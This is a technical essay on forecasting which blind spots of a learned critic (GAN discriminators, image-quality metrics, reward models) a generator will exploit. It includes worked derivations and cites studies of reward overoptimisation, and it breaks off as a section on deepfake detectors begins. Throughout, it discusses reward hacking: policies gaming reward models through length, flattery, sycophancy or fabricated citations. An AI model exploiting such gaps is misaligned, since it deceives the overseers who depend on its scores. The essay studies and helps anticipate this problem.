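# How a Learned Critic's Blind Spots Predict What a Generator Will Exploit

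## Generators, critics and the two kinds of blind spot

Many models that produce images, speech or text learn from scores that a second model gives their output. The first model is the generator, and the second is the critic. A critic can be a discriminator, which estimates whether a sample is real or generated; a metric of image or sound quality; or a reward model, which developers usually train on human preferences. Nobody can write down a formula for a convincing face or a helpful answer, so developers use the critic's learned score as an imperfect substitute.

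A critic has a blind spot wherever its score departs from what its designers wanted it to judge. Training changes the generator's output to raise the score, and an exploit is a change that keeps or raises the score without the intended improvement. If exploits follow from blind spots, a developer could list the critic's blind spots before training and predict how the generator will go wrong. Whether this works must be tested, and it depends partly on how the critic and generator interact during training.

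### A critic that changes with the generator

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, dates from 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes random noise $z$ and turns it into a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and returns $D(x)$, an estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. Both networks act on one quantity:

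$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$V$ is high when the discriminator $D$ gives real samples a high probability and generated samples a low one. Training alternates between updating $D$ to raise $V$ and updating the generator $G$ to lower it, with one or more discriminator updates (one in the original experiments) before each generator update.

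For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{data}(x) / (p_{data}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{data}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated samples. If some kind of image is three times as common among real samples as among generated ones, $D^*$ is 3/4 for that kind, and the generator gains by making more of it. If the generator makes too many, $D^*$ drops below 1/2 and the generator gains by making fewer. The process stops when the two distributions are the same and $D^*$ is 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for models of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, and they said that the proof does not cover real networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the classical conditions for convergence do not hold with neural networks because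 the game is nonconvex on one side and nonconcave on the other.

The fact that the generator never receives the real data directly matters more for blind spots than the proof does. It learns about photographs only through the discriminator's gradient, which is in effect a list of small changes to the output that would raise $D$. If $D$ does not respond to an error, the error produces no gradient and is not corrected. The 2014 paper already contains a related warning from earlier work on classifiers, which had shown that a network can recognise a class with great confidence in an image that has none of the attributes a person would look for.

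This kind of discriminator is an adaptive critic, because training updates it alongside the generator. Researchers still use the method. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified GAN that compares well with diffusion models, which make images by removing noise step by step. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) also alternates between updating the generator and the discriminator.

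### A critic that stays fixed

Language models usually learn from a different arrangement. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a version of the language model GPT-2 and showed people four continuations of the same text, from which they picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model $r$ to predict those choices. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy, to raise

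$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the continuation, $\pi$ is the probability under the policy, and $\rho$ is the probability under the model it started from. The subtracted part is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If training makes a continuation ten times as likely, the penalty is $\beta \ln 10$, about $2.3\beta$, and the change is roughly worthwhile only if the continuation gets more than that in extra reward. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model is valid, since the reward model learned from samples of the starting model and may be badly wrong about other text.

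A frozen critic is a reward model that developers train once and never update. Ziegler and colleagues also tried collecting fresh human choices on the policy's current output and retraining the reward model 19 times during training. On one summarisation task, human labellers preferred the policy trained with the retrained critic over the one trained with the frozen critic 71% of the time. For simple style tasks, such as producing cheerful text, the frozen critic did about as well. Frozen and adaptive critics are therefore two ends of a scale, and much of what developers do in practice falls between them.

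The same method works for images. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, describes ImageReward, a critic trained on experts' preferences among images, whose scores were then used to fine-tune an image generator. Best-of-N sampling uses a critic without changing the generator's parameters. It draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation produces outputs with a high predicted reward but no matching true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect under controlled conditions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised policies against the smaller models. The ground-truth score rose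 at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

The KL penalty does not fix this. In those experiments it acted much like stopping the training early, because the true score at a given distance from the starting model was no better with the penalty than without it. The penalty can even do harm. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a setting in which training without the penalty suppressed reward hacking. Adding a penalty of strength 0.3 removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

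### Insensitivity and spurious preference

A critic can fail to react to something that matters or react to something that should not count. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) drew this distinction for image classifiers in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They assumed an oracle, in practice a human, who judges whether a change to an image alters its true class. A classifier is too invariant if its output stays the same when the true class changes, and too sensitive if its output changes when the true class stays the same. They constructed images with quite different content for which a network returned exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 of its classes.

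A critic can fail through insensitivity or spurious preference. An insensitive critic does not react to an error, so the error stays uncorrected. A critic with a spurious preference rewards something irrelevant or harmful, so the generator produces more of it.

A critic for portraits might average each two-by-two block of pixels before it computes a score. If the generator's layers happen to leave a faint chequerboard on the skin, the light and dark pixels cancel within every block. The pattern doesn't change the score, so training doesn't remove it. A critic for holiday photographs might learn to give extra points for orange because its training data contained many well-liked sunsets. A generator that began with ordinary pictures would then, after enough training, produce orange kitchens and orange dogs.

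The generator produced the chequerboard and the critic failed to remove it, whereas the orange came from the critic. Predicting the chequerboard therefore requires knowing something about the generator's tendencies as well as the critic's blind spots. The critic's preference for orange is enough to predict which way the output will move, but not how far.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes spurious preference as $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $r$ is the critic's score, $q$ is how acceptable an output really is, $s$ is a feature that happened to earn reward in the preference data, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Even when $\alpha = 0.8$, which puts most of the weight on quality, an output that gives up 0.2 units of $q$ to gain one unit of $s$ is worse but scores higher, since its score changes by $-0.16 + 0.2 = +0.04$. Insensitivity is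 different because $r$ entirely omits part of what makes up real quality.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces both failures to compression. A single number cannot capture everything people value, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may get the same score, while easily measured traits such as length are still captured and get too much weight. This is a plausible explanation of why critics have blind spots, but finding out which ones a given critic has requires measurement.

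Insensitivity and spurious preference need different tests. To find insensitivity, a tester adds increasing amounts of a known error to good outputs and plots the critic's score. A score that stays flat while quality falls suggests that the critic is insensitive to that error. To find a spurious preference, the tester compares counterfactual pairs, which are outputs that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature, and checks whether the score rises steeply while quality stays the same or drops. A search for steep slopes will miss insensitivity, which is also harder to find by chance. A tester can follow the critic's gradient towards whatever the critic rewards without a hypothesis, but the gradient doesn't point to errors the critic ignores, so the tester has to think of those first.

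Repairing one failure can make the other worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed, on 87% of test images, to keep its correct answer under any change below a certain size. They then altered digits within that limit so that people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the digits altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. It ignored small changes even when they turned one digit into another. The trade-off may be milder for reward models, which are critics rather than classifiers, but it is a good reason to test for both failures after any repair.

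It also matters whether the critic is frozen. The orange would probably not last against a well-trained discriminator, because $D^*$ falls below 1/2 wherever generated images are more common than real ones, and orange kitchens would soon lower the score. But no amount of retraining would let a critic detect the chequerboard if its architecture averages the pattern away first. A forecast about a frozen critic can therefore rest on one measurement of the finished model, while a forecast about an adaptive critic needs something that survives retraining, such as the architecture. Real adaptive critics don't fit this account neatly, and Wang and colleagues conclude that critics and policies which adapt to each other often stabilise blind spots instead of removing them.

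### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. A slow fade from light to dark has low frequency, while hair, fabric and one-pixel chequerboards have high frequency. The Fourier transform splits an image into components of different frequencies and gives the strength of each.

Take a row of four pixels with brightness 9, 4, 3, 4. It is the sum of three simpler rows:

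| Component | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow wave, one cycle | +3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Fast wave, alternating | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The power of a wave is the average of its squared values, here 4.5 for the slow wave and 1 for the fast one. Without the fast wave, the row would read 8, 5, 2, 5. A critic that first averages neighbouring pairs gets 6.5 and 3.5 with or without the fast wave, so it is exactly insensitive to that wave. Anyone who knows about the averaging can predict this without training anything.

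In two dimensions, the waves are striped patterns that run in various directions. Averaging the power over all directions gives the reduced spectrum, a single curve from coarse to fine detail. Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) use this curve in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* to compare generated images with real ones. They describe it as falling roughly exponentially in natural images, which leaves very little power at high frequencies. An error there can barely change the brightness and still be large relative to the power a real image has at those frequencies. Detectors of GAN images use such errors.

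Frequency suits this kind of testing because a tester can add or remove a known amount of it in any picture. Text has no such ready-made scale, so testers of language critics have to choose features like length or flattery one at a time.

### What counts as a forecast

A forecast can concern the kind of exploit, its size, or its onset, meaning the training step at which it becomes common. Predicting one of these correctly does not guarantee predicting the others. Gao and colleagues forecast size. For best-of-N sampling, they proposed that the true score follows $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty). They settled on the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, so they rightly call it "a true advance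 prediction". A developer can use the curve to estimate how much true score further optimisation will gain or lose, but not whether a loss will come from padding, flattery or something else.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of preference data. In its law, the achievable gain grows as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. When the amount of data is the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. This law also predicts the size of the gain without predicting what kind of blind spot the generator will exploit.

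A critic's blind spots do not by themselves determine what a generator will exploit. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified policy mathematically. In the simplest version, the push that training gives to an output equals its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. If two outputs have the same undeserved advantage, but the policy produces one of them one time in ten and the other one time in a thousand, the more common output initially gets a push a hundred times as strong. Errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces have a negligible effect over a training run of limited length. Some errors even help, such as a low score for a mediocre answer on which the policy would otherwise have got stuck. A critic therefore probably has more blind spots than the generator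 will exploit, and when exploitation begins depends on the generator as much as on the critic.

Explaining an exploit after the fact is much easier than predicting it. Suppose a policy has begun to write very long answers. A researcher tests the reward model, finds that it favours length, and has an explanation that may well be right. But the same reward model may also favour bulleted lists and apologies, and the policy may not have exploited either. The researcher had no reason to test for those biases, so they are never counted as misses. Someone who forecasts exploits before training has to commit to a list, and can be wrong either by naming an exploit that never appears or by leaving out one that does.

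The two procedures may use the same measurement and differ only in when they make it. The choice of test material can blur even this difference. If the tester measures the critic on outputs from a generator that has already trained against it, those outputs already contain the exploit the test is meant to predict.

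## Measuring a critic in advance and turning the result into a forecast

A developer can measure a finished critic without running the full training. The developer can add known patterns to an image and record the score, compute which small changes affect the critic most and least, optimise an image directly against the critic, or let the critic choose among a generator's own outputs. Each method finds blind spots that the others miss. To turn any of these results into a forecast, the developer must combine it with some knowledge of the generator.

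### Adding one wave at a time

The striped waves of the four-pixel example make convenient test patterns. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used them on image classifiers. They took a pattern $U_{ij}$ with a single frequency and direction, scaled it to length 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), and added it to a test image $X$:

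$$\tilde{X} = X + r\,v\,U_{ij}$$

Here $v$ is the strength of the wave and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. They did this for every pattern on many images and plotted the classifier's error rate as a heat map with one cell per frequency. Someone testing a critic would record the change in its score instead.

On small photographs, with $v = 4$, an ordinary classifier made many errors at all but the lowest wave frequencies. Adding random noise to the training images made it far more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest ones. Two critics with the same architecture can therefore have different heat maps, so the tester has to measure the one that will be used.

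Yin and colleagues gave every wave the same strength, but most of a photograph's power is at low frequencies, which can reverse the result. Suppose a critic's score changes by 1 point per unit of a slow wave and by 4 points per unit of a fast one, while a typical photograph contains 10 units of the slow wave and 0.5 of the fast one. The slow wave then changes the score by 10 points and the fast one by 2.

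| | Slow wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|
| Score change per unit | 1 | 4 |
| Amount in a typical photograph | 10 | 0.5 |
| Score change at equal amplitude (1 unit each) | 1 | 4 |
| Score change at natural amplitude | 10 | 2 |

The critic seems most sensitive to fine texture at equal amplitude and to coarse shapes at natural amplitude. Both results are correct, but the right amplitude for a forecast is the one the generator will produce. Natural amplitude therefore suits a generator that leaves a component out, since the error is exactly as large as the missing component, but not one that adds a strong chequerboard, which may contain far more of the fast wave than any photograph does.

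Training can widen the gap between the two results. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) reports that as image networks of one type became deeper, their sensitivity to each frequency came closer to the strength of that frequency in the training images. Suppose a critic follows this pattern and a fine frequency has a tenth of the amplitude of a coarse one. The critic is then a tenth as sensitive to the fine frequency, so at natural amplitude that frequency changes the score only a hundredth as much. The ordinary classifier that Yin and colleagues tested did not follow this pattern, so a tester shouldn't assume that a critic will.

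A critic's weak response to a pattern is a blind spot only if people can see the pattern, and people also miss very fine or very faint ones. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) therefore compared 34 image and video quality metrics with human vision in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*. They gave each metric a plain grey image and a copy with a small striped patch, varied the frequency and contrast of the stripes, and checked whether the metric's response followed the human detection threshold. People are most sensitive to stripes at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of visual angle, but SSIM, a standard metric that compares local structure in two images, responded too little to these middle frequencies and most to the highest ones. Its alignment with human thresholds was 0.062, against 0.682 for MS-SSIM, a version that works at several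 scales. A reasonable guess is that a generator trained on SSIM would leave middle-frequency errors behind, but Hammou and colleagues did not train one.

The measured alignment also depends on the background. LPIPS is a learned metric that compares two images by their features in an image classifier. One version had an alignment of 0.393 for stripes on plain grey, but 0.879 for stripes on top of other stripes, where people find faint patterns harder to see. Generated images are rarely plain grey, so the second figure is probably more useful for a forecast.

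If the critic is a language model that accepts images, a tester can question it in words. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that gives the model images of stripes at varying contrast and a prompt such as "Is there an observable pattern in the image?" The threshold is the contrast at which the model answers yes half the time. The test uses several prompts because the answer could depend on the wording.

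All these tests add one pattern at a time, while real flaws combine many. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on noise that matched the average strength of simulated fog at every frequency. The classifier became more robust to single low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the simulated fog itself fell from 96% to 91% at the lightest level and from 74% to 46% at the heaviest. The heat map had improved at the frequencies where fog is strongest, so a forecast based on it would have wrongly predicted higher accuracy on fog.

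### Finding the directions of greatest and least sensitivity

Testing waves one by one is slow, and for small waves a single gradient can replace it. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) proved in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the Fourier transform of the score's gradient gives the score's response to a small amount of each wave. Averaging over 1,000 images per dataset, they found that networks were consistently more sensitive to some frequencies than others, and that the pattern depended on the training data, the training method and the architecture.

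There is no need to restrict the search to waves. A direction, in what follows, is any pattern of pixel changes, and the aim is to find the patterns to which the critic reacts most and least. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, worked out how to do this for models of human vision. Let $f(x)$ be the list of features that the model computes from an image $x$, and let $A = \partial f/\partial x$ be its Jacobian, a table of how much each feature changes per small change in each pixel. Adding an amount $\alpha$ of a pattern $u$ of length 1 changes the features by about $\alpha A u$, and the length of that change is

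$$\alpha\sqrt{u^\top F u}, \qquad F = A^\top A$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of a model with random noise of equal strength added to each feature. Its eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are the patterns to which the model is most and least sensitive. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 4, one unit of the first pattern moves the features by 10 and one unit of the second moves them by 2. Viewers who resembled the model would need five times as much of the second pattern as of the first to notice it.

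For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, $F$ has about 4.3 billion entries, but a program can multiply a vector by $F$ without storing the matrix. Berardino and colleagues started with random noise, multiplied it by $F$, scaled the result back to length 1, and repeated. Each multiplication enlarges the component along the most sensitive direction relative to all the others, until only that one is left. To find the least sensitive direction, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of $F$ and ran the procedure again.

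They then tested the results on people, who saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and chose the one that looked more distorted. The threshold was the amount of distortion at which viewers were right 75% of the time. A good model should produce a "most noticeable" pattern that people detect in tiny amounts and a "least noticeable" one that they detect only in large amounts.

Three of the models had been trained on the same human ratings of distorted images. On ratings held back from training, their correlations were similar, at 0.86 for a general-purpose convolutional network, 0.84 for a model built on the classifier VGG16, and 0.82 for a small model that imitates early stages of human vision. When nineteen viewers then looked at the extreme patterns, the small model predicted what they could see far better than the other two, although it had only 12 parameters and the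 convolutional network had 436,908. Someone choosing a critic by its agreement with human ratings would have picked the convolutional network without discovering its blind spots.

This test covers only the most and least sensitive directions, so, as *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) points out, it cannot distinguish two models that agree on those directions and differ elsewhere. It also cannot rank the least sensitive directions of a reward model. A reward model returns a single number, so its Jacobian has just one row and $F$ has just one eigenvalue above zero. Every pattern at right angles to the gradient therefore counts as perfectly unnoticeable, which leaves tens of thousands of directions tied for least sensitive. To address this, the tester can use the reward model's internal features instead of its score, or average $F$ over many images.

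Averaging also helps because sensitivity varies from image to image. In *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023) added faint noise to about 48,000 small photographs and calculated each metric's sensitivity by dividing the difference it measured by the size of the noise. The five metrics were generally more sensitive to noise in smooth images than in cluttered ones. A formula using two statistical properties of the images predicted sensitivity with a correlation of 0.77. Part of a critic's sensitivity is therefore predictable from the images alone, but sensitivity measured on smooth portraits may be a poor guide to sensitivity on crowded streets.

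### Optimising pixels directly against the critic

Gradients and Fisher matrices describe small changes, but training can move a generator far from its starting point. To test a critic over larger changes, a tester can optimise an image's pixels directly for the critic's score. *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to 17 metrics that judge an image by comparing it with an undistorted original. Each run started from random noise or a compressed copy of the original, then adjusted the pixels to improve the metric's score. If a metric is safe to optimise, this procedure should recover the original.

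The score improved substantially for all 17 metrics, but many of the final images were worse than the compressed copy. Optimising MS-SSIM, NLPD (which imitates early human vision) or DISTS (a learned metric that tolerates swapping one patch of grass for another) did recover the original. Ding and colleagues attribute the failures to metrics that discard information about the image before comparing. Such a metric can give a near-perfect score to many different images, and optimisation may end at any of them. The chequerboard example showed the same kind of insensitivity.

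Ding and colleagues used the results to discard unsuitable metrics, and also left out some that resembled others. They kept ten of the 17 and added mean absolute error, the average difference between pixels, to make eleven. They used each of the eleven to train one network for each of four tasks: removing noise, sharpening blurred images, enlarging small images and compressing images. Training the 44 networks took about 1,000 hours of GPU time. Twenty-five people then compared the networks' outputs in pairs, with the original image alongside.

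In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric scored better on that metric than the networks trained on other metrics, so the training had worked. But people preferred the networks trained on MS-SSIM and mean absolute error for removing noise, and those trained on DISTS and LPIPS for the other three tasks. Networks trained on many of the more elaborate metrics did worse than those trained on mean absolute error. One of these metrics, VSI, agreed better with human ratings on a standard dataset of distorted colour images than the other nine metrics did, yet the deblurring network trained on it produced severe ringing (false ripples beside edges).

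Ding and colleagues did not formally check whether the pixel test predicted the networks' faults, but their results allow a rough comparison for eight of the eleven metrics.

| Metric | Optimising pixels | Faults of the trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| MS-SSIM | Recovered the original | Blur, lost texture |
| NLPD | Recovered the original | Blur, a red tint after compression |
| DISTS | Recovered the original | Some noise left in smooth areas |
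| FSIM, GMSD, VSI | Result depended on the starting image | Ringing |
| MAD | Result depended on the starting image | White dots |
| CW-SSIM | Result depended on the starting image | Blur, a repeating pattern |

The pixel test predicted artefacts fairly well. All five metrics that depended on the starting image later produced conspicuous artefacts, and the three that recovered the original had milder faults. But the test did not predict blur, which was a frequent fault in all four tasks, probably because it has a single right answer that the optimisation can reach. A deblurring network has only the blurred image to work from, and many sharp images could have produced it. Something close to their average is blurry but still gets a reasonable score from MS-SSIM or NLPD. Blur therefore depends on the task as well as the critic, so a test that leaves out the task cannot predict it.

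The pixel test came before the networks, so it counts as an advance measurement. But nobody wrote down predictions, and the comparison above is retrospective. Ding and colleagues also discarded the worst metrics before training, so we can't know whether those would have produced the worst networks. The evidence that the test can screen out bad critics is stronger than the evidence that it can predict which artefact will appear.

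Sometimes reading a metric's formula is enough to forecast how a network trained on it will fail, without running any test. GMSD measures how much the distortion varies across an image, so a large distortion that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score. It also ignores absolute brightness, and the denoising network trained on it produced rather dark pictures.

### Letting the critic choose among the generator's outputs

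Optimising free pixels may turn up exploits that no real generator would produce, because the pixels can take any value. In a best-of-N test, the tester takes the output that the critic scores highest out of N for each prompt and checks how these winners differ from the average output. They might be longer or more flattering, for example. This test has the opposite limitation, since it covers only what the generator already produces.

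The amount of optimisation this involves has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the generator's outputs that score below a given output, and suppose there are no ties. An output wins only if the other $N-1$ all score lower, so best-of-N makes it $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners. Since the average of $\log u$ for a winner is $-1/N$,

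$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general the formula gives an upper limit. For $N = 16$ it gives $2.77 - 0.94$, or about 1.8 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For $N = 1{,}000$ it gives 5.9, and even for the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues used it gives only about 10. Best-of-N therefore needs few samples to reach a small divergence, but the number needed rises quickly as the divergence grows.

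*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking repairs to reward models by running best-of-N or a short training run with at least two different starting policies, and tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

### Deriving the forecast

Training with a KL penalty usually goes further than best-of-16, and its end point can be calculated. The objective is the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy $\rho$. Define a new distribution by

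$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the critic's score and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy $\pi$, a line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it is best when it is zero, so the optimum is $\pi^*$. In words, if one output scores $\beta$ points more than another, training makes it $e \approx 2.7$ times as common relative to the other as it was at the start.

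To get from outputs to features, describe each output by a list of measurements $\phi$, such as its length and the number of apologies. Measure them relative to the starting average, and suppose that they follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $S$. This matrix has the variance of each feature on its diagonal and the covariances between features elsewhere. Suppose also that the score is linear, $r = g^\top \phi$, where $g$ lists the critic's weight on each feature. For text, a tester can estimate these weights from counterfactual pairs. The optimum then has a density proportional to

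$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^\top S^{-1}\phi + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, g^\top\phi\right)$$

Completing the square shows that this is again a Gaussian with covariance $S$, but its mean has moved from zero to

$$\Delta\phi = \frac{S g}{\beta}$$

Lamparth and colleagues use the same result in their analysis. This result is the forecast, and it equals the critic's weights multiplied by how much the generator's outputs already vary, divided by the strength of the penalty.

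In an example with $\beta = 0.1$ and two uncorrelated features, the critic puts a weight of 1.0 on feature A, which hardly varies in the generator's output, and 0.3 on feature B, which varies a lot.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's weight $g$ | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Variance at the start | 0.01 | 1 |
| Standard deviation at the start | 0.1 | 1 |
| Forecast shift $Sg/\beta$ | 0.1 | 3 |
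| Forecast shift in standard deviations | 1 | 3 |
| Shift under best-of-16, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.7 |

The generator exploits B more than A, even though the critic's preference for A is more than three times as strong, so a developer who ranked the critic's biases by weight alone would have predicted the wrong order. After training, the average output has as much of B as only about one in 740 outputs had before.

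The last row of the table comes from the same assumptions. The score has a variance of $1.0^2 \times 0.01 + 0.3^2 \times 1 = 0.1$, so its standard deviation is 0.316, and the best of 16 Gaussian draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The features therefore move by $Sg \times 1.77/0.316$, in the same direction as the forecast and a little over half as far. A tester can thus use best-of-16 to find which features will move most without estimating $S$ or $g$. The trained policy moves further in the same direction, to 5 nats from the start, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16.

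For uncorrelated features, the amplitude of each test pattern should be one standard deviation of its feature across the generator's own outputs, rather than a fixed value for all patterns or a value taken from natural images. Adding that amount changes the score by the feature's weight times its standard deviation, which is 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. Dividing by $\beta$ gives the forecast shifts in standard deviations, 1 for A and 3 for B.

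A feature can increase even if the critic puts no weight on it, because it may be correlated with a feature the critic rewards. Suppose the critic puts no weight on feature C, but C has a covariance of 0.5 with B. The forecast for C is $0.5 \times 0.3/0.1 = 1.5$, so C increases along with B. For instance, if longer answers contain more factual errors, optimizing against a critic that rewards length will also increase errors.

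$S$ should describe the variation among answers to the same prompt. If answers differ in length mainly because some questions are harder, the policy has little length variation to exploit, since it can't change the questions. The scale of the score also matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, so ranking accuracy alone is not enough for a forecast.

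### What a generator can reach by gradient steps

GANs and many image models have no KL penalty, and the generator learns directly from the critic's gradient. The forecast then has to come from the generator's own Jacobian. Let the generator produce an image $x = G_\theta(z)$ from noise $z$ with parameters $\theta$, and let $J = \partial x/\partial\theta$ record how each pixel responds to each parameter. If $\nabla_x r$ is the gradient of the critic's score with respect to the pixels, one small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $\eta J^\top \nabla_x r$. The image therefore changes by about

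$$\Delta x = \eta\, J J^\top\, \nabla_x r$$

Here $JJ^\top$ plays the same role as $S$ did earlier. Suppose the critic's gradient is 1.0 along pattern A and 0.3 along pattern B, and $JJ^\top$ has diagonal entries of 0.01 for A and 1 for B, with zeros off the diagonal. The step moves the image by $0.01\eta$ along A and $0.3\eta$ along B, which is thirty times as far, as in the Gaussian example.

In the extreme case, $JJ^\top$ maps a pattern to zero, and the critic's preference for that pattern has no effect on the generator. For example, a generator whose last layer copies every pixel into a two-by-two block cannot produce a one-pixel chequerboard, however much the critic rewards one. Optimising the pixels directly against the same critic would produce the chequerboard at once, falsely suggesting that the generator will learn to produce it too.

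The generator makes every image with the same parameters, so a step that improves one image changes others too. For two noise inputs $z$ and $z'$, the effect of a step on the second image on the first depends on $J(z)J(z')^\top$. A generator trained against a critic that rewarded orange only in sunsets could still make kitchens slightly orange, if it uses the same parameters to colour both.

This product of Jacobians is called the neural tangent kernel. In very wide networks it barely changes during training, which makes the mathematics tractable. *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (Franceschi et al., 2022) applies it to the discriminator and shows that any account of the gradients the generator receives has to include the discriminator's architecture.

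$S$ measures how much outputs vary before training, while the related $JJ^\top$ measures how easily they change when the parameters do. A generator might always produce the same shade of blue, yet need only a tiny change to its parameters to produce another. $S$ is used to forecast the end point of training with a KL penalty, and $JJ^\top$ to forecast the next small step.

When the critic is insensitive to an error, both formulas predict only that the error will not change, provided that the critic puts no weight on it and nothing correlated with it earns a reward.

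### Where the linear forecast breaks down

Real scores are rarely linear, and a slight curve can change the forecast a great deal. If feature B contributes $0.3\phi + \gamma\phi^2$ to the score and has a starting variance of 1, the forecast shift becomes $0.3/(\beta - 2\gamma)$. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0$, this is 3, as before. At $\gamma = 0.04$ it is 15, and at $\gamma = 0.05$ or more there is no stable optimum, because the reward grows faster than the penalty. If the curve bends the other way, with $\gamma = -0.05$, the shift is only 1.5. A tester might have trouble telling these critics apart on the outputs that the starting generator usually produces.

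Rare behaviours are more worrying because their distribution is far from Gaussian. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a fabricated citation, which earns an undeserved 0.5 points, and $\beta$ is again 0.1. The variance is about 0.001, so the linear formula predicts an increase of $0.001 \times 0.5/0.1 = 0.005$, from 0.1% of answers to 0.6%. The exact optimum multiplies the odds by $e^5 \approx 148$, which puts the behaviour in 13% of answers. Best-of-16 would probably miss it too, because fewer than 2% of the groups of 16 would contain even one example. However, a training run of limited length may never reach the exact optimum. The analysis by Shang and colleagues suggests that it often won't for very rare outputs, because training reinforces them so little at the beginning.

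The weights depend on which answers the tester measures them on. A reward model may give longer answers higher scores up to 300 words and ignore length beyond that, so the weight on length is positive among short answers and zero among long ones. Once training has changed the policy's answers, the weights from the audit distribution may no longer apply, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution alone can rule out such a failure. One remedy is to forecast a short stretch of training, train that far, and measure again, although each new measurement can then be used to forecast only the training that follows it.

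With an adaptive critic, the formula for $\Delta x$ still holds for each small step, but adding up the steps requires knowing how retraining will change the critic's weights.

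## What deepfake detectors find in the frequency spectrum of generated images

A deepfake detector is a classifier that learns to tell real images from generated ones. A GAN's discriminator has the same task, but it works while the generator is being trained, and researchers usually build a detector afterward. The detector is therefore an outside check on the discriminator. If a very simple detector can separate generated images from photographs, training has left an error that the discriminator should ideally have removed.

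Detectors measure errors after they have appeared, so they can't test a forecast of them. They can still show which errors a good forecast would have had to include, and comparing different kinds of generator gives some evidence about where the errors come from.

### Four early detectors

Between November 2019 and March 2020, four research groups reported that they could reliably tell GAN images from photographs. Three of them used the frequency spectrum directly.

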